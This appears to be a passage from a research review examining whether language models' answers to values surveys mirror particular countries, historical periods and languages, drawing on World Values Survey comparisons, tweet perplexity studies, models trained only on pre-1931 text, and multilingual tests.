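BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, matched these societies least closely, as one would expect if the corpus shapes the answers. But the models Zhou and colleagues compared also differ in size, age and post-training, any of which could explain the result.

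### How well models predict English from different places

If post-training alone caused geographic skew, base models should show none. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well two families of base models predicted English-language tweets from 927 places in 130 countries. The families were BLOOM and Facebook's OPT, which was trained only on English. Because all the tweets were in English, differences in difficulty between languages did not affect the comparison.

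Their measure was perplexity, which follows directly from the penalty that a model minimises in pretraining. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token of a text with *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers built 86,186 samples of about 3,900 words each. To keep topics similar, they included one tweet in each sample for each of 250 common words, such as "family" and "money". The table shows average perplexity for the largest tested version of each model, in standard deviations from the overall average. Negative numbers mean the model predicted the tweets better than average.

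| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Netherlands | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both model families favoured the United States and Britain, and their scores for other places were largely similar. Excluding the smallest BLOOM model, the models' scores across places correlated in the upper 0.80s. Larger models had much the same skew as smaller ones.

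Dunn and colleagues expected the models to fit people in richer countries better, since they have more access to the internet, but found no clear relationship with GDP per capita. Population size didn't explain the pattern either, nor did international air travel, which they used to measure how well connected each place was. For example, the models predicted Nigerians' tweets better than Malaysians', although Malaysia is much richer and far more of its people are online.

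This counts against a simple version of the adoption argument, in which a country's influence on a model rises steadily with its internet access. It is weaker evidence against the argument as a whole, partly because the people who tweet in English are an unusual group in many countries. China blocks Twitter, so its English tweets probably come largely from Hong Kong, foreigners and people with international contacts. In the Philippines and Malaysia, many people mix English with local languages, and even a few Tagalog or Malay words would raise a tweet's perplexity. Differences like these could hide a real relationship with access. The researchers also did not test internet use itself.

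Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers match the writer's views. A model may predict a Texan pastor's tweets and a New York atheist's equally well, but its default answers can't match both of their views. The study does show that models are skewed towards American and British writing before any post-training.

### Which Europeans do models match?

Comparing individuals is a better test than comparing countries, because people in the same country share its laws, media and general level of wealth. Wightman and colleagues could compare individuals because the European Social Survey records 15 social characteristics of each respondent, including education, income, religion and daily time online.

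The table shows the largest gaps they report for several of these characteristics, averaged over the models. The last column converts each gap into steps on a five-point question, where one step is worth 0.2 in their scoring.

| Better match | Worse match | Gap | Steps on a five-point question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People struggling most | 0.039 | 0.19 |
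| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| People with a Western migration background | People with a non-Western one | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The results for income and education fit the adoption argument. The match improves with education, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. People in white-collar jobs match better than people in manual ones, and the unemployed match worse than average. The better-matched groups got access first and probably wrote more online. But they also write most printed text, so the pattern may not come from the web.

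Models also match less religious people better, and people of no religion are over-represented among internet users in some surveys. The researchers suggest a more specific reason, which is that several of the questions concern gender equality and gay and lesbian rights, and most models either refuse these questions or answer in favour of equal rights. Religious respondents with traditional views will disagree with such answers however much text their community has put online.

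Nine of the ten models matched women better than men, the opposite of what the adoption argument implies. Men came online earlier in most places and wrote more of the best-known sites. If men wrote 84% of a corpus, which was their share of Wikipedia's editors in 2008, a 20-point disagreement between the sexes would move the corpus's average 6.8 points towards men's views, compared with an even split. The one model that didn't match women better was Claude Opus 4.7, which often answers in the middle of the scale. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, also found a slight lean towards women's answers when they gave WVS questions to versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen.

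The gap is only a twentieth of a step, too small to show that models hold women's values. But the models show no sign of the male lean one would expect from text written mostly by men. Wightman and colleagues think the questions on gender equality may explain this result too. If they are right, a handful of survey questions, perhaps together with post-training that favours equality, outweighed any influence from the mostly male writers.

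The heaviest and lightest internet users both matched well, while people in between matched less well. The researchers suggest that the heaviest users may match because they wrote more of the training text. The adoption argument predicts that result, but not the good match with the lightest users.

Daily time online is missing for 22.5% of respondents, more than for any other characteristic. Many of these people may be offline, since someone who never uses the internet has no daily total to report. If so, the "lightest users" would mostly be people who go online regularly but briefly, and we would learn little about non-users. The averages also don't adjust for other characteristics, and light users may be concentrated in countries or occupations that match well for other reasons. Hours online are also a poor measure of how much people write.

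Differences by age and place of residence don't support the online-presence explanation either. On average, the youngest and oldest respondents matched the models worst, but the pattern differed so much between models that the average means little. People living on farms or in the countryside matched best of all the residential groups, at 0.0145 above the overall average, although rural people generally came online later than city dwellers.

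### Why do the gaps between countries remain?

Swedes might match a model better than Bulgarians simply because more of them are educated, financially comfortable and secular. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up. Where graduates were rare, for example, each one counted for more. If social make-up explained the differences between countries, reweighting should have shrunk them a great deal.

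The differences between country averages barely shrank. Their standard deviation fell by about 15% for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, and by less than 10% for every other model. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241, and for DeepSeek V4 from 0.0231 to 0.0228.

This rules out one simple version of the wealth explanation, but wealth could still matter. The survey records income partly by decile within each country, so a Bulgarian and a Swede in the same decile can have very different incomes, and reweighting does not correct for that. A prosperous, highly educated society may also change the views of its poorer and less educated members through its schools, laws and newspapers.

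Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance between individuals in how well they matched a model, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics explained together. The lowest figure was for Mistral Large, which tends to give middle answers. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. Allowing the effect of one characteristic to depend on another explained little more, so the same kinds of people seem to match better across most of Europe.

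These percentages aren't comparable with the 44% and 72% from the study of websites, because that study predicted the averages of 21 countries, while this one predicted the answers of individuals, who vary far more. A large effect of country also doesn't by itself show an effect of internet history, since "country" includes every way that Swedes as a group differ from Bulgarians.

The adoption argument doesn't easily explain why Sweden ranks at the top. Swedes came online early, but there are only about 10 million of them, so they can't have written more than a small part of any large corpus. If the corpus explains the match, the models must have learned these answers mostly from people elsewhere who think like the average Swede, plausibly educated, secular writers in many rich countries. A country's match would then depend on how closely its people resemble the web's main authors, and its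 own presence online might hardly matter.

### How could researchers separate the explanations?

Wealth is a competing explanation for which countries a model matches, but it is also part of the adoption argument because money helped people get online. A regression that includes both wealth and internet use can help distinguish the two explanations. If wealth matters only because it gives people access, a model should match richer countries no better than poorer ones with the same internet use. If internet use is merely a sign of wealth, then among equally rich countries, a model should match those with more internet use no better than the rest. The regression would also need to include schooling and religion.

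Such a regression should use past levels of internet access, because nearly everyone in rich countries is now online. Access in Britain and France differed by only eight percentage points in 2024, but by 27 in 2005. The two countries are about equally rich, so the adoption argument predicts that models should match Britons better than they match the French, although researchers would have to account for the dominance of English. The Gulf states are also rich and almost everyone there is online, but their cultures differ greatly from northern Europe's, so a poor match with them would show that wealth and internet access don't guarantee a good match.

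It is easier to check whether the choice of survey questions affects the match. In twenty-one of the European questions, respondents rate how similar they are to a person who values, say, adventure or obedience. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral's medium-sized model, country explained much less of the variance on these questions than on the full set, which also covers climate change, trust and gay rights. Wightman and colleagues also had to drop eight questions because at least one model never answered them. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. Reporting the match by topic would show whether the better match with women, or with Swedes, depends on a few questions.

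Post-training could produce a similar ranking of countries in models from different companies if the companies all train their assistants to support equal rights. Comparing base models with the finished assistants would test this. The research behind Stanford HAI's policy brief made that comparison for groups within the United States.

All of these methods compare things that already differ in many ways, whereas an experiment could change the supposed cause directly. Researchers could make three versions of one large corpus, with each country's share of the text matching its share of the world's internet users in 2000, 2010 and 2024. They could then train an identical model on each version and ask all three the same survey questions before any post-training. If the default answers changed with the mix of countries, that would show that who was online matters, at least for models of that size.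 The main obstacle is that small base models, the only kind most universities can afford to train from scratch, often answer survey questions erratically.

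## Do models express the values of an earlier period?

A pretraining corpus contains text from many years, so a model might express values that were common when people wrote the text but are now rarer. Most web text in recent corpora is fairly new, which should limit this effect but doesn't rule it out.

A model's default answers may reflect a different period than its estimates of people's views in a particular country. For example, a model could answer questions about divorce the way people did in 2025 when the prompt names no country, but estimate Indians' views as they were in 2006 when asked about India.

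### Which period do default answers resemble?

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' default answers with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which ran from about 2005 to the early 2020s. The comparison used the 75 opinion questions that all three waves share. The prompt asked the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, without naming a country or year.

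Their score depends on how far one would have to shift the model's answers along the scale to turn them into a country's answers (the Wasserstein distance). For a question with *N* options,

match = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

If a model puts everyone at "very important" and everyone in the country says "rather important", the next of four options, the distance is 1 and the match is 0.67. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, this measure depends on the order of the options.

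GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest survey wave best, but the researchers had also used that wave to choose which countries to include. They kept a country only if its match with the model was within 0.02 of its match with the average of all countries' answers. This left six countries and territories for GPT-5, including Argentina and South Korea, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including Germany and the United States. Most countries matched the models less well than they matched the world average, so the rule favoured countries whose answers in the latest wave, but not necessarily in earlier ones, happened to be close to the model's.

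Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good fit with recent opinion: the people who rate models' answers during post-training are alive today, and mobile internet and social media have produced a great deal of recent text. They did not test either explanation. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because a model asked to estimate how people "may respond" will probably estimate how people today would respond.

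Another explanation is that many countries have become more permissive over the past two decades, so a very permissive model will fit the latest survey best, whatever made it permissive. Suppose a country's average rating of homosexuality rises from 5 to 6 to 7 on the ten-point scale over three waves. A model that always answers 10, as GPT-4o did in Nguyen and Ahmad's test, is closest to the third wave, although its answer doesn't resemble the country's opinion in any of them.

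### Which period does a model's picture of a country resemble?

Daryani and colleagues tested four current models using 40 countries that had each taken part in at least three waves of the World Values Survey, for a total of 134 national surveys from about 1999 to 2023. They prompted the models without a country's name, with a country's name, and with both a country's name and the year of one of its surveys.

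The researchers gave a model the name of a country but no year, and found which of the country's surveys was closest to the model's estimate on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The lag is the number of years between that survey and the country's latest one. They left out four countries whose positions on the map had barely changed. The last row of the table, calculated for this report from the survey dates, shows the lag that would result from picking one of each country's surveys at random.

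| | Average lag in years | Countries where the latest survey was closest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 56% |
| Survey picked at random | about 8 | 30% |

Yet when the researchers averaged the distances over all the countries, every model was closest to the latest surveys, as Liu and colleagues found for default answers. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose acceptance of divorce rose from 60% in 2012 to 70% in 2018 in each of two countries, and a model estimates 64% for the first country and 72% for the second. Its average error is 4 points against the 2018 surveys and 8 points against the 2012 ones, so it fits the 2018 surveys better overall. But its estimate for the first country is closer to the 2012 figure, which gives that country a lag of six years. The second country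 has no lag, so the average is three years.

In this example, the model overestimated one country and underestimated the other, and only the underestimate affected the lag. A lag can't be negative, because there is no later survey to match, so errors can raise the average lag but never lower it. The models' average errors of 0.15 to 0.24 units were also large compared with the real changes in some countries. Brazil, Serbia and Japan each moved less than 0.15 units per decade, so which survey is closest depends partly on chance. Claude's result is hard to distinguish from picking surveys at random, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9 to 9.3 years. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance, so their estimates contain some information about recent opinion.

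The direction of the errors is a better test. Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so an outdated picture should place them too far towards tradition and survival. Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, by about 0.05 units. But Qwen placed them too far towards the secular end, and Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression, both the opposite of what a lag would produce. At most, some models' estimates are slightly out of date on religion and authority.

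### Do models know how countries have changed?

Naming the year of a country's latest survey in the prompt changed the models' average error by less than 0.01 units. This is unsurprising because a prompt with no year already implies the present. Asking about different years is more revealing, because it tests whether a model's answers change and whether those changes are correct.

Ten of the countries moved fairly steadily in one direction. In a typical one, Claude's estimates showed 45% of the actual change between the first and last surveys, Gemini's 56%, GPT's 58% and Qwen's 68%. A model would understate the change just as much if its estimate for 2000 were too modern as if its estimate for 2018 were too dated, so the shortfall doesn't show that the models express the values of an earlier period.

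The models' estimates usually moved countries in roughly the right direction, but so would a rule that made every country more secular and self-expressive each year. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates also matched when each country changed. They shuffled a model's estimated changes between periods, comparing, for instance, its estimate for 2005 to 2012 with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If the estimates captured the timing, shuffling should make them less accurate. It clearly did for Gemini and barely did for Claude, while GPT and Qwen showed no reliable difference. The test is weak because most countries had only two periods to swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT's estimates also captured some of the timing, but Qwen's still did not.

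Countries that change course are harder to estimate for a model that has learned only the general trend. The researchers identified six such countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe moved in one direction on the map between 2001 and 2012, then almost doubled back by 2020, turning 146 degrees and covering a total of 0.49 units. Claude's estimates turned at the right time and by almost the right angle, but covered only 0.09 units. The other three models' estimates turned by less than 60 degrees. Across the six countries and four models, the estimates showed both a sharp turn and at least half of the real movement in only four of 24 cases.

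Daryani and colleagues point out that the models may have learned more about how countries changed than simply mentioning the year can reveal.

### What else could make a model's picture out of date?

If the lag is real, old text is only one possible cause. Survey results take time to appear, and researchers and journalists go on discussing them for years. People have had twelve more years to discuss a survey from 2006 than one from 2018, so a model could learn more about the older results even if it were trained only on recent web pages. Publication delay alone is a weak explanation for most of these countries, whose latest surveys took place between 2017 and 2020, but it is more plausible for India, whose latest survey was in 2023.

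Much of a model's training text about a country also comes from foreigners, textbooks and encyclopedias, which may repeat old descriptions long after people's views have changed. Daryani and colleagues note that most of the East and Southeast Asian countries where the models did worst have languages with plenty of web text. A shortage of text is therefore probably not the main problem there, but the study did not test any cause of the errors.

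The World Values Survey's eighth wave could help separate some of these explanations. Researchers could save estimates from models trained before its results appeared, then check whether those estimates are closer to the new results or to the seventh wave's. These models can't have memorised the new results or learned from discussions of them.

None of these comparisons changes the date of the corpus. Prompting a modern model to act as if it lived in the past is a poor substitute for training on older text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a modern model did not write in period style even when the prompt included examples of period prose. Fine-tuning on such prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The paper tentatively concludes that researchers may need to pretrain models on old text.

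### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have now trained language models on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 54 billion tokens and restricted its fine-tuning answers to words found in the historical sources.

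*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued with text like a newspaper column of the time. The smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These few samples show that the models learned the prejudices of their sources, but the wording of the first prompt made prejudiced text very likely, so the samples are weak evidence about the models' default answers.

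In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison while preparing a study of how people see the past. They had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve moral issues, such as contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work, and sampled each model 25 times per sentence. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve issues. In the answers chosen for the study, talkie's answers described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful".

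Ten out of twelve probably overstates the general difference, because the researchers deliberately chose contested issues. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 attempts, so the researchers made it choose between a positive and a negative verdict. The answers from talkie were divided on spanking and euthanasia.

The researchers also compared talkie's answers with Gallup polls on eight of the issues, and it agreed with the public on five. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls date from between the mid-1930s and 1969, so public opinion may have changed after people wrote talkie's training text. There is also little reason to expect a close match because, as Yakura and colleagues note, the surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. Some groups were therefore over-represented in text long before the internet. *Chronologic* (2026),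 a test of how well models represent the past, adds that training may smooth over the differences between the people who did write.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in far more than the date of their training text. GPT-5.5 is a leading commercial model with extensive post-training. Talkie's corpus also contains some later material, since the model has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned its chat version on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Yakura and colleagues say in one place that the version they used was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not, so it is unclear how much the training with Claude affected their results.

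Levine and colleagues have already made a better comparison possible by training a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The developers have compared the two models' knowledge, language skills, numeracy and programming, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of their values. Putting World Values Survey questions to both base models, before any post-training, would show whether replacing the corpus changes the answers.

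Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of time, because the twin learned from web pages while talkie learned from scanned books and newspapers, which have different authors and subjects. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cutoffs ranging from 1900 to 2000. If each model learned from the same kinds of publication, a steady change in their answers would be strong evidence that the date of the text matters. Copyright makes such a series hard to build. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because later works had not yet entered the public domain in the United States.

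## Do a model's values change with the language used?

A pretraining corpus mixes languages as well as periods. People in Turkey write most of its Turkish text and people in the Netherlands most of its Dutch text, while English text comes from all over the world. A multilingual model might therefore answer a question about divorce as Turks would when asked in Turkish and as the Dutch would when asked in Dutch. The English-speaking majority of the early web would then have little influence on people who use the model in Turkish. But the model might instead express the same judgements in every language, learned mostly from English, in which case that majority would influence all of its users.

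### Separate values or one set?

Pretraining gives a model reasons to do both. Predicting Turkish text well requires knowing the judgements that are common in it, which favours separate values. But the same parameters process every language, and a model that has seen few Turkish passages on a topic can lower its penalty by reusing what it learned from English. The likely result is a mixture, which a simple formula can represent:

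answer in a language = *w* · (view of its speakers) + (1 − *w*) · (view shared by all languages)

*w* is 1 if the model has separate values for each language and 0 if it has a single set. Subtracting the model's answer in one language from its answer in another removes the part they share, so *w* equals this difference divided by the gap between the two groups of speakers. If Turks and the Dutch are 4 points apart on a ten-point question and the model's Turkish and Dutch answers are 1 point apart, *w* is 0.25.

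A model's answers can also change with the language without moving closer to the views of that language's speakers, for example because a question was translated oddly or the model has a weak grasp of the language. A test therefore has to check whether any change is towards those speakers' views.

Even a change in the right direction has two possible explanations. The model may have learned Turkish writers' values, or it may guess from the language that the user is Turkish and answer as if the prompt had named Turkey. Researchers vary the prompt's language and the country it names independently to find out how much language adds to naming the country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), for example, uses English and Chinese prompts, each with an American framing, a Chinese framing or no framing.

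### The first multilingual tests

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review the early studies in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). In 2023, Arora and colleagues tested three small models that fill in missing words. In 13 languages, each model completed sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is [MASK]" with a word like "important" or "unimportant". The answers differed between languages, but the differences didn't match those between survey answers from the corresponding countries. Choenni and colleagues later repeated the test with another model and found only weak correlations with the survey data. None of these models had been trained as assistants, so post-training can't explain why their answers didn't match the speakers' views.

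In the best-known early test of assistants, published in 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to four models in Arabic and English and compared the answers with those of Egyptians and Americans. Each prompt described an imaginary respondent's sex, age, region, education, social class and marital status. All four models matched the Americans significantly better, and asking in Arabic did not consistently improve the match with Egyptians. Durmus and colleagues had found much the same with their translated questions. But in a 2023 study of ChatGPT, Cao and colleagues found that prompts in a country's own language generally improved the match, although the model still matched Americans best.

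*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models gave fairly consistent answers within one language but sometimes expressed different values in Chinese and in English. It also found that small and large versions of the same model differed more in the values they expressed than models from different developers did.

### Eleven languages, with and without a named country

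Rigouts Terryn and Bulté then ran their own, much larger test. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 332,640 responses. They paired each of eleven languages with one country, and native speakers checked the translations.

The researchers first asked the questions without specifying a perspective, but the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time "not at all important" on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. They therefore analysed only prompts that asked for the perspective of "a human" or of a person of a given nationality.

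The table shows how closely the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions correlated with people's average answers. A correlation of 1 means the model and the people rate the same things high and the same things low. The first three columns of figures compare the models' answers with those of people in the named country. The last column compares the models' local-language answers with those of Americans.

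| Country and language | English, "a human" | Local language, "a human" | English, nationality named | Local-language answers compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Turkey (Turkish) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| India (Hindi) | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Iran (Persian) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| China (Chinese) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
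| Russia (Russian) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Germany (German) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Netherlands (Dutch) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Switching from English to the local language improved the match for eight of the ten countries and raised the average from 0.35 to 0.44. Naming the nationality in English instead raised it to 0.52, and doing both raised it to 0.54. Language therefore has a small effect. In seven of the ten languages, the models' answers were still much closer to Americans' answers than to those of the language's speakers.

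People in the other three countries, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, answer much as Americans do. The models matched the Dutch almost as well when prompted in English as in Dutch, so the good match in Dutch doesn't show that the models learned their values from Dutch writers. The models matched Russians slightly worse when prompted in Russian than in English.

For each question, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also checked whether the models' answers varied across countries as people's answers do. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when the prompt was in the local language, 0.44 when it was in English and named the nationality, and 0.38 when it was in the local language and named the nationality. Much of the variation that language introduces therefore seems to have little to do with national opinion.

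The averages hide large differences between topics:

- On the importance of religion, language made a clear difference in some cases. On a scale where 1 is "very important" and 4 is "not at all important", the models averaged 1.9 in Arabic and 3.4 in Chinese, compared with 1.0 among Egyptians and 3.3 among Chinese people. That makes *w* about 0.7. But the models averaged 2.7 in Turkish and 2.8 in English, while Turks averaged 1.5 and Americans 2.3, which makes *w* only about 0.1.
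- On homosexuality, the models rated it as highly justifiable in nearly every language. Relative to the average answer, the spread between languages was about a sixth of the spread between the countries' populations.
- On suicide, the models' answers varied between languages almost as much as people's answers vary between countries, but the two were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

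A model can therefore express nearly separate values in different languages on one question and nearly the same values on another. Individual models also depart from the average. DeepSeek-V3 rated religion as less important in Arabic than in Chinese, although Egyptians say it is more important to them than Chinese people do.

### Does better Danish bring Danish values?

If a model learns a people's values along with their language, models that are better at a language should match its speakers' values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with nine models: three from OpenAI, and several sizes each of Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

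The researchers prompted the models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their replies, rather than asking the models for their own opinions. Another model then labelled each reply as for, against or neither. If seven imaginary people were in favour, one was against and two were neither, the score was 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers compared these scores with the share of real people in favour, according to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The prompts named no country, so language was the only clue to which people the model should imagine.

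Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better, in all four languages. For OLMo, this was true only in Danish and Dutch. OpenAI's models showed no reliable relationship in Danish or Dutch, and in English and Portuguese the more capable models matched speakers worse. The study therefore found links in some cases, but no consistent link across models and languages. How consistently a model answered the same question when asked again strongly predicted its match in every language.

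The languages were chosen to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Danish text comes mostly from Denmark, so values learned in pretraining should make a model's Danish answers resemble those of Danes. Most post-training is in English, so values learned there should make the answers resemble those of Americans. In Danish, only one of the nine models was closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Dutch none was closer to Americans than to the Dutch. All nine were closer to Americans than to people in Portuguese-speaking countries when answering in Portuguese, and closer to Americans than to people in other English-speaking countries when answering in English.

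Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text from a single country gives a model a clearer picture of that country's values. But models would also produce the same results in Danish and Dutch if they expressed one set of values in every language and those values resembled northern Europe's. Several other studies have found that models' default answers are close to northern European ones. Comparing the models' English answers with Danes' views would help to distinguish these explanations.

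The results are also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested six models, Rystrøm and colleagues reported nearly the opposite pattern, with five models leaning towards American values in Dutch and none in Portuguese. Between the two versions, they added the OLMo models, replaced the model that labelled the replies and revised how they selected the survey questions. Because the method allows such a reversal, it can support few conclusions about a particular language.

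### Moral dilemmas and newer models

Moral dilemmas test a model's judgment of particular cases rather than the general attitudes that surveys measure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues, who gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 moral dilemmas in six languages. The models' biases changed with the language, most in low-resource languages and least in English. The models may have different values in different languages, or they may have understood some dilemmas poorly, which is also most likely in low-resource languages.

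*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that words in a dilemma that draw attention to a moral value, such as care for others, changed whether models judged an act permissible. The effect differed between languages, in ways that only partly matched known cultural differences. Similarly, the language used changed models' answers about suicide without bringing them closer to the views of its speakers.

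*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey in 13 language-country pairs. It compared prompts in which language was the only clue to the country with three kinds of prompt that mentioned the country. Mentioning the country often changed the answers substantially, though not always towards those of the country's people. So even in recent models, naming a country has effects that using its language alone does not. The study's 21,008 responses work out at one per model, question, language-country pair and kind of prompt, so the results are vulnerable to random variation.

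Fluency can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions originally written in 11 language groups. Models that did well in many languages still had large gaps in their knowledge of local culture. The test doesn't measure values, but a model with little knowledge of a society is unlikely to have learned that society's values in detail.

### Why do the studies disagree?

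Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers define success differently. Liu and colleagues report that switching to a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons, while AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that models stayed closer to Americans. Both patterns appear in the table above, where switching to Turkish raised the correlation with Turks' answers from 0.08 to 0.28, but the model's Turkish answers still had a correlation of 0.69 with Americans' answers.

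The choice of countries matters for a similar reason. Danish and Dutch speakers' views are already close to the models' default answers, so a study of those languages will tend to find a good match between the models' answers in the local language and the speakers' views, while a study of Arabic or Hindi will tend to find a poor one.

Languages also don't correspond neatly to countries. An Arabic prompt could come from Egypt, Morocco or Iraq, and a model that gave an average Arab answer would seem wrong when compared only with Egyptian data. Hindi is the first language of fewer than half of Indians, but the survey average covers the whole country. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by using only countries where the World Values Survey had interviewed everyone in one language, but they still had to represent Spanish with three of the twelve Spanish-speaking countries in the survey.

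Translation can change the question. The English version of the World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex", while the German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A model with identical values in all three languages could reasonably give three different answers. Researchers can still fairly use the official translations to compare a model with people who answered the same version, but the differences in wording are a problem when they compare a model's answers across languages.

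Models also refuse more often in some languages than in others. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 for a human perspective, it gave a usable answer to 92% of the Japanese prompts but only 36% of the Persian ones. A comparison between the two languages therefore depends partly on which questions the model answered.

### Does training in more languages change the picture?

Post-training could weaken any differences between languages that a model learned in pretraining. Google fine-tuned Gemma mainly on English examples, yet the finished models can follow instructions in Danish and Portuguese, so at least some of what a model learns from English examples carries over to other languages. It is harder to tell whether values carry over too. The nearly uniform answers about homosexuality are consistent with that, but a view shared across languages from pretraining would also produce them.

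Researchers could directly test whether values learned in one language carry over to another. They would train one copy of a base model on the preferences of English-speaking raters and another on those of Hindi-speaking raters, then question both copies and the base model in both languages. If the English-speaking raters' preferences changed the first copy's Hindi answers as much as its English ones, their values would have carried over completely.

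Fine-tuning a model in a language doesn't guarantee that its answers will match those of the language's speakers. Of the eleven languages that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested, Meta had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 for only four: English, German, Hindi and Portuguese. Yet the model's answers matched those of people in the Netherlands and Japan much better than those of people in India and Brazil. Choenni and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought their model's answers slightly closer to survey data, especially when the training text was multilingual.

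The subject matter of the examples may count for more than their language. Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text according to whether they contained anything specific to a culture, such as a custom, a holiday or a social norm:

| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
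| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning, written by volunteers in many languages | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference optimisation, with a diverse group of raters | 50% |

Much of the drop after pretraining comes from mathematics, which makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci examples and 89% of those in OpenThoughts. But the comparison probably exaggerates the drop. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the other datasets, and longer texts are more likely to mention a custom or a holiday. Their CulturaX sample also contains far more text in smaller languages than a typical corpus would. Aya and PRISM show that developers can collect post-training data with plenty of cultural content, but both are small, and PRISM is mostly in English.

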